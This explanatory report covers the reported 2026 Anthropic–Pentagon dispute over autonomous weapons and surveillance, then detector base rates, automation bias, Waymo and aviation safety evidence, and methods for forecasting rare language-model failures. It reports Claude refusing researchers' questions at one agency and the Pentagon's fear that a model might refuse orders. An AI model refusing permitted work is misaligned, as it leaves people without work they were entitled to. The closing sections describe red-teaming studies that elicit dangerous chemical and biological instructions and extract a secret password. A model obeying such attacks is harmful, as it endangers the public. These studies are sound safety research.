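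Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

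### A technical objection and a moral one

Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets with no human involved. He thought they might prove critical to national defence, and he supported partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine. But he said that today's frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for full autonomy, and that Anthropic would not knowingly sell a product that endangered American troops and civilians. He had offered to work with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, on research to make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

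Amodei's objection to mass surveillance was mainly moral. The US government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. He worried that AI could automatically assemble these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, on a huge scale. Anthropic also raised a technical concern with the Pentagon, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But a more accurate model would strengthen the moral objection to surveillance, even though it would weaken the case against using AI in weapons.

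Anthropic's concerns about weapons went beyond reliability. Amodei added that autonomous weapons need oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist. In an essay in January, he had called for firm limits on military and surveillance uses of AI to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A better model would not remove those concerns. Still, his emails to the Pentagon support the view that the refusal was based on technical limits. On 15 January, he wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". His public statement did not include a failure rate or specify what rate would be acceptable.

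### The Pentagon's position

In a memorandum of 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had other suppliers, which had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over it.

He held that the law and the military chain of command should set the limits on operations, without suppliers adding their own. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche later made a similar argument, saying that operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Amodei agreed that the military makes military decisions, but not that this obliged Anthropic to supply a product for every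 lawful purpose. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic and the Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon also denied any intention of doing what Anthropic had ruled out: carrying out domestic surveillance or firing weapons without a human in the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it. He concluded that Anthropic's restrictions would have had no practical effect.

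A restriction can cause trouble even for a customer that never means to break it, because somebody has to decide what it covers. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. The California court described this as an offer of flexibility, but an officer in the middle of an operation would probably see it as a liability. Thayer (2026) made the same argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the government's side. Thayer argued that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system creates uncertainty about whether the system will be available.

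### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's own policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

The directive requires such weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban the weapons or require a human to approve each shot. A commander might exercise that judgement by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what kind of target, then leave the individual attacks to the machine. This requirement is weaker than the military's reported assurance that a human would remain in the kill chain.

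The testing requirements are demanding but contain no numbers. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. If the weapon can't complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or ask for instructions. It must be robust enough to make unintended attacks unlikely and limit their consequences. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

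Mowshowitz, in *AI #158*, thought the dispute over weapons was needless, because both sides wanted to keep the directive and wait until the systems were ready. But the Pentagon can rewrite the directive, which is an internal policy, without asking Congress or its suppliers. If it relaxed the testing rules, a weapon that passed the weaker tests could still fall within "all lawful uses". Anthropic's restriction would have stayed in force until the company agreed to change it. So even if both sides agreed that the technology wasn't ready, they may still have disagreed about who should decide when it was.

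### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it did not, he said, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

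Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down the first designation on 27 August. It was based on Section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that this meant covert acts, not open insistence on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company due process. She blocked the government-wide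 ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The second designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that training Claude to decline certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because of a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

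Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" had to mean something hostile or deceptive because it appears in a list that begins with "sabotage". National Law Review observes that, under the majority's reading, the government could designate almost any company that can send out software updates.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's complaint that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor. On 18 November, the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court is not known to have ruled.

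Two days later, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those bans would cover far more than the two restrictions described in the California ruling. The same article reports that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

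### The fear that the model would refuse

The government also argued that Claude was unreliable, but for different reasons. In the memorandum justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned that the model might "drift", and that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box" with hidden biases.

Anthropic rebutted the first of these claims with evidence, which the government didn't dispute, that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. An installed model doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivery. Lin replied that the same risk exists with any opaque AI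 model and with many other suppliers' software.

The D.C. Circuit relied on the narrower worry that Anthropic can't switch Claude off but can, before delivering a model, train it to decline certain requests. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

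The evidence for this was thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two items:

- Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, the version for national security work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved such refusals.
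- Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would break its terms of use. In the California case, the government traced a similar complaint to a remark by an unnamed executive, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

Neither item shows how often Claude Gov would refuse a military order. The court didn't need to know, because it asked only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour. An engineer would want to know the refusal rate, which would be fairly easy to measure because the Pentagon already tests each model with prompts that imitate real tasks, and a tester can usually recognise a refusal at once. If a model received 3,000 independent and realistic orders and refused none, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on its refusal rate at 0.1%. According to Bloomberg's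 *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer, Dunbar, pointed to the simpler remedy of not buying a model that doesn't meet the government's needs.

Anthropic feared that a weapon would attack when it shouldn't, while the Pentagon feared that it would fail to attack when needed. A developer can often reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, for example by training a model to decline when it is unsure.

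### A 99% accurate detector that is usually wrong

Sensitivity is the share of hostile objects a detector flags, and specificity is the share of harmless objects it does not flag. Suppose both are 99% and one object in 1,000 is hostile. Out of 100,000 objects, 100 are hostile and 99,900 are harmless.

- The detector flags 0.99 × 100 = 99 hostile objects and misses one.
- It also flags 0.01 × 99,900 = 999 harmless objects.

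It raises 1,098 alarms, and 999 of them are false:

999 / (999 + 99) = 91%

The detector is right about 99% of all objects, but a weapon that fired at every alarm would hit a harmless object about ten times for every hostile one. The reason is the base rate, the share of objects that are hostile in the first place. Harmless objects are so common that 1% of them far outnumber all the hostile ones. The same detector performs very differently in other places:

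| Hostile objects | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

A system that works well against a column of tanks in a desert could therefore be disastrous over a city, even if it recognises tanks equally well in both. Whether a system is reliable enough depends on the mission. A language model might combine reports from sensors and decide what to do about them, and probably wouldn't detect the targets itself, but the arithmetic applies to any system that looks for rare targets.

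Something like this happened in the 2003 Iraq war, when US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado jet and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In its 2005 report on the Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine enemy missile attacks and about 41,000 coalition flights. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every attack, even a very low rate of mistaken identity was likely to result in deaths.

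### Whether human review catches the errors

The obvious remedy is to have a person check each alarm. If the reviewer also has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and makes mistakes independently of the machine, they will approve attacks on about 98 hostile objects and 10 harmless ones. The share of attacks aimed at harmless objects falls from 91% to about 9%, which is still far too high for a weapon.

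The value of human review depends on the reviewer's independence. Patriot missile crews had people at the controls, but the Defense Science Board found that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. People tend to accept a machine's answer even when they have good evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, students using it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students working without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges showed it was wrong.

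Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%. These specialists were doing their normal work and were not under fire.

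*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) examined a task closer to the military case, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the results may not apply to trained crews, but they suggest that a short course on AI could make an operator's judgement worse.

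If a reviewer accepted all of the real alarms in the example above and 65% of the false ones, 649 of the 748 attacks would hit harmless objects, so the share of wrong attacks would fall only from 91% to 87%. Skitka's students had an aid that was usually right, whereas this detector is usually wrong, so a real crew would probably start to dismiss its alarms after a few days. But rejecting alarms indiscriminately wouldn't help either. A reviewer who rejected nine in ten at random would approve about 100 false alarms and 10 real ones. The share of wrong attacks would still be 91%, and nine-tenths of the hostile objects detected would escape attack.

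Human review therefore reduces errors only if reviewers have time to think and either have information the machine lacks or use the same information better. A military could improve the odds by making reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. It could also plant false alarms among the real cases and count how many the reviewers catch. Without such a measurement, having "a human in the loop" gives little indication of how many mistakes get through.

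### What evidence would satisfy the condition

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons should lapse if the systems become reliable enough, but the company has not published a threshold. The base-rate example shows roughly what a modest threshold would require. Suppose one object in 1,000 is hostile, the detector finds 99% of the hostile ones, and no more than 1% of attacks may hit harmless objects. The detector could flag only about one harmless object in 100,000. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would have to run it on about 300,000 independent harmless objects without a single false alarm.

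Collecting 300,000 images is easy, but making the tests independent and realistic is much harder. An enemy will also look for objects that fool the system, so Directive 3000.09 calls for tests against adaptive opponents, and no number of error-free tests could permanently establish the system's accuracy. When Anthropic replaces a Claude model with a newly trained one, the old results are only indirect evidence about the new model, so much of the testing must be repeated.

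The threshold could also be relative to human performance. Amodei compared autonomous weapons with trained, professional troops, and soldiers make terrible mistakes too. If a machine attacked fewer civilians than soldiers did on the same mission, refusing to supply it could lead to more deaths. To establish that, testers would need to measure both under the same conditions and assess how serious the errors were as well as how many there were. A machine could have a lower average error rate and still be more dangerous, because thousands of copies could make the same mistake within minutes.

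A contract could have addressed much of the dispute over whether the systems are ready. It could have named the missions, the acceptable rates of wrongful attacks and of refusals, and an independent body to run the tests, and ended the restriction for any mission whose tests the system passed. The research Amodei offered might have produced some of the evidence. Without a stated threshold, Anthropic can keep saying the systems aren't ready however good they become, and the Pentagon can declare them ready whenever it wants to use them.

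## Driverless cars: showing that fatal errors are rare

Driverless cars offer the longest public record of an attempt to show that a machine rarely makes fatal errors. By the end of June 2026, cars from Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had travelled 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They injure people much less often than human drivers do over the same distance. Waymo doesn't yet claim that they kill fewer people, because deaths are so rare that even this distance is too short for a firm comparison.

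### The 275-million-mile calculation

In 2013, road crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Three years later, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no worse. At 95% confidence, the rule of three gives the distance:

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

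A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

This figure applies only if nobody dies. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers usually takes longer. If their death rate were 20% below the human one, a study would need more than 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it were 5% below, the study would need 215 billion. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This hardly affects the 11 billion figure, because about 99 people would die over that distance, but it matters if the improvement is large. If the death rate were 80% lower, an exact calculation gives the cars an 87% chance of convincingly beating the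 human rate within 578 million miles.

A developer can also count events that are more common than deaths. Bishop (2016), in an email to other safety engineers titled *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested counting crashes, since seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from becoming fatal. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that driverless cars match the human rate of reported crashes, and 3.9 million without an injury would show the same for injuries. But a low crash rate implies a low death rate only if driverless cars' crashes are no deadlier than those of human drivers.

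### Why new software reopens the question

Miles driven with an old version of the software are good evidence about a new version only if the update made nothing worse. An update that fixes how the car behaves at roadworks might introduce a fault at railway crossings.

Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles in four metropolitan areas by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). It drove another 92 million there in the next six months. At that pace, a version of the system that stayed in use for two months would cover about 30 million miles. Even if nobody died, those miles alone could rule out only rates above 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the average for human drivers.

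Waymo therefore combines the miles from all versions of its driving system. It argues that splitting them would leave too little data, and that studies of automatic emergency braking combine several manufacturers' systems in the same way. This is a sensible way to measure what Waymo's cars have done so far, but it provides much weaker evidence about a newly installed version.

### Waymo's crash record

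Waymo's researchers have published two comparisons of its cars with human drivers in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury, and the second covered 56.7 million miles. The company now applies the same methods to newer data on its website. The table covers all 271.3 million miles, driven in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and its intervals don't include any uncertainty in the human rate.

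| Crashes with | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The differences between Waymo's cars and human drivers are too large to be due to chance. Waymo's cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. At intersections, they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had 404. The improvement was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 where human drivers would have had 169.

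In most Waymo crashes that cause an injury or set off an airbag, the other driver probably hit the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 such crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo had stopped at a sign or a traffic light. In 24 other crashes, somebody ran into the Waymo from a different direction.

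*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) provides a partial check that doesn't depend on mileage data. It compares the mix of crash types for all the driverless operators that report to the US regulator with the mix for human drivers. Intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of the driverless crashes, which is consistent with Waymo's results. However, this method can't show how often the cars crash.

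### Disputes about the human baseline

Waymo's percentage reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. In San Francisco, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 90% below the human benchmark of 6.71. In Los Angeles, it had 0.86, only 65% below the benchmark of 2.49. Waymo's San Francisco rate is 73% below the Los Angeles benchmark.

Some of the gap between the cities is real, because dense streets have more crashes. Waymo adjusts each city's benchmark to give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

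Another dispute concerns crashes that people never report. The US regulator estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, while Waymo has to report all of its own, so the company adjusts the human injury rate upward. The national estimate may not fit Waymo's cities, but without the adjustment the reduction in injury crashes would only fall from 82% to about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for serious-injury crashes or crashes that set off airbags.

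Critics also point out that the average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted people in old cars. Waymo replies that these people are on the road now, so the comparison should include them to measure its effect on safety. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a stricter comparison over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for all drivers and 90% lower than those for drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be stricter still, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

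Empty cars could also bias the results, since a Waymo on its way to a customer has nobody inside to hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is about the same.

A harder problem is that the comparison covers only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. For example, on a rainy day in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it wasn't equipped to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. Understanding AI recounts that four vehicles got round it safely, but a fifth hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, and two passengers complained of back pain.

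The Waymo was apparently untouched, so this crash would not count against it. The crash also happened on a freeway, and the comparison covers only surface streets. The human figures leave out untouched vehicles too, so that rule applies equally to both. But if driverless cars stop in dangerous places more often than people do, the comparison will miss some of the harm they cause.

### Whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths

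Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. If nobody had died, 271.3 million miles would put the upper bound at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the average for human drivers in 2013. But in January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, so this death counts, and the company needs at least 435 million miles to bring the upper bound down to the human average.

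The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for a city taxi. It includes rural highways, where speeds are higher, and motorcycles, whose riders die about 20 times as often per mile. The death rate on the streets Waymo uses could be quite different, and if it is lower, Waymo would need to drive more miles to show that its cars are safer.

The indirect evidence is encouraging. Serious injuries are far rarer with Waymo's cars than with human drivers, and Waymo's software can't be impaired by alcohol and is designed to keep to the speed limit. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own car in each driver's place. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

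So Waymo's cars probably cause fewer deaths than human drivers would. But reconstructions of human drivers' crashes can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make.

### How Waymo decides that a car is ready

No company could drive 275 million miles before its first release, so Waymo has to rely on other evidence. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's twelve criteria for approving new software, which cover matters such as cybersecurity, obeying traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians, and stops that block traffic.

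Much of the evidence comes from simulation. In one kind of test, another road user does something dangerous, and Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the road. Each scenario counts for or against the software, depending on which does better at avoiding a collision or limiting injuries. Every group of scenarios has a minimum passing score, so the software can do worse than the model in some scenarios and still pass.

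Waymo also predicts how often the new version will crash at each level of severity by combining real collisions with simulations of how near misses could have turned out. It tracks how often its engineers are still discovering new situations of the most dangerous kind, much as Li and colleagues do in their method for deciding when to stop testing.

Specialists report on each criterion to a committee of senior managers. The committee makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. No single criterion automatically blocks a release, but individual events have stopped some releases. A separate team writes the safety case for this whole process, but that team and its reviewers also work for Waymo.

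The board decides both whether and how to release the software. It can bar driving in conditions such as dense fog, introduce the new version gradually, and cap the miles the fleet may drive in each city. A cap limits the harm from an error that the tests missed. If the evidence rules out only rates above 10 deaths per 100 million miles, a cap of one million miles keeps the expected number of deaths to at most 0.1.

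Waymo enters a new city in stages. Its cars first drive with a specialist behind the wheel, then carry employees without one, and finally carry the public. In July 2026, Waymo was about to start the employee stage in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. In Houston, it opened the service in February to people from a waiting list and carried more than 100,000 riders before admitting everyone on 20 August. In California, Waymo also needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles, which approved its current operating conditions in November 2025.

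This process is much more detailed than anything the frontier developers have published about accuracy. But it has the same weakness as OpenAI's unpublished bar for GPT-6.1 Astra, because Favarò and colleagues do not give the targets. They say industry and regulators will have to agree on those, and Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to judge whether a car is ready.

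### Errors found after release

One event can quickly end a release, as happened to Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that General Motors controlled. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, but its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

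California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars. It later admitted that a report it gave federal regulators had left out that one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

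A count of crashes would record this as one injury crash started by a human driver. It would not show that the car made the injuries worse after it had stopped, so counting crashes instead of deaths can miss a serious fault. The case also shows that a regulator's decision may depend as much on whether it trusts the company as on the crash rate. Cruise's cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver, far too few to establish anything about deaths.

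Waymo's best-known error after release involved school buses. American drivers must stop for a bus that is letting children on or off, but in autumn 2025 Waymo's cars passed stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin. Austin's school district counted at least 19 cases. In December, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars, which meant updating it without taking the cars off the road. The district reported further violations after the update.

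None of the cars hit a child, so these errors don't appear in the injury figures. Waymo had millions of miles of experience and a specific criterion for obeying traffic rules, but still released software with this fault.

### Why testing can't certify aircraft software

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades earlier. Regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. At 25 miles an hour, human drivers cause a death about once in 3.7 million hours, so the aviation target is about 270 times as strict.

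By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a computer fails less than once per billion hours would require 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. That would take one computer about 340,000 years, or a thousand computers running in parallel about 340 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and concluded that no feasible amount of testing could establish such a rate.

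Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion that year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a record without failures implies about the future. For someone who starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a program will run for another t hours, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Judged by test results alone, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To have a 99% chance of getting through the next million hours, it would need to have already run for 99 million without failing. Engineers can justify more confidence only with evidence from outside the tests.

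In aviation, the evidence that fatal software errors are rare comes largely from how engineers design and check the software. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, developers trace every requirement to the code and to a test. The checks are stricter when a failure would have worse consequences, and people other than the programmers carry out many of the most important ones. The standard doesn't assign the finished software a failure rate.

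Aircraft designers also use redundancy, meaning that several components do the same job so that one can fail safely. Suppose each of two flight computers fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

0.00001 × 0.00001 = 1 in 10 billion

This beats the target by a factor of ten, and tests can establish the failure rate that each computer needs. But suppose that 1% of one computer's failures have a cause that also disables the other. The two then fail together about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. The engineers would again need an impossible amount of testing to prove that shared failures are rare enough.

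Copies of a program share all its faults. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, carried two navigation units with identical software. In both units, the software had to store a number too large for the space available, and the backup shut down a fraction of a second before the main unit. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

Having different people write each program helps less than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because different programmers made equivalent mistakes. Boeing's 777 uses three different types of processor in each flight computer so that a flaw in one type doesn't affect all three, but that can't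 correct a mistake in the specification.

A fleet of driverless cars has a similar weakness because a fault in the software affects every car running that version. Waymos in both Atlanta and Austin passed school buses because of the same fault, whereas a person with that habit affects only one car.

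## Forecasting and limiting rare errors in language models

Testers can sometimes estimate how close a language model came to failing, because it computes a probability for every token it could produce. If it refuses a dangerous request, they might work out that it had one chance in 10,000 of complying. By contrast, a crash count doesn't show how close a driverless car came to crashing on its other trips. Some researchers use the probabilities from language models to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. Others try to limit errors while a model is in use, by withholding doubtful answers or by running the model several times and checking the results.

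### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, set out to predict a widely used model's worst behaviour from a small test. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, start from a prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model gives a specified bad output when it answers that prompt once. This chance varies enormously between prompts, and a few of the riskiest often account for most of the danger. The method has four steps:

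1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test prompts and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Riskier prompts get higher scores, and the two logarithms spread out probabilities that are all close to zero.
2. Rank the scores. The i-th highest marks roughly the top i/m of all prompts. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth highest score marks the top 1%.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.
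4. Extend the line to n prompts, the number expected in real use. The riskiest of them should score about as high as the level that one prompt in n exceeds:

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is approximately straight.

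Suppose that a test of 1,000 prompts gives a = −3.32 and b = −14.28. The line then implies these probabilities:

| Number of prompts | Chance of a bad output from the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 3 |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But 100,000 users' prompts would probably include one that produced the bad output about one in ten times it was sent.

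To test the method, Jones and colleagues measured how likely several Claude models were to give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. From 100, 500 or 1,000 of these, the researchers forecast how likely the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts was to elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000.

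The extreme-value method's forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. For a dangerous failure, how often the forecasts are too low may matter more than the average error.

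Small risks can also add up. If each of a million prompts had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output would be 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk too, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 prompts.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, which a computer can calculate in a single pass. But a model can reveal the same information in many ways, so in a smaller trial the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the riskiest prompt would work more than half the time.

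The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones requires extrapolating by six orders. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but nobody has checked. They also found that the method tended to overestimate more the further it extrapolated.

### Rare prompts that the test left out

The forecast can fail badly if real use includes a dangerous kind of prompt that the test lacked. Jones and colleagues studied only what happens when the number of prompts grows, not when what people ask changes. Even when the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source, a small test can easily miss a rare kind.

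In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) told a model to keep a password secret and sent it prompts designed to extract it. Particularly effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. At that rate, a test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, even a carefully fitted forecast line describes only the ordinary attacks.

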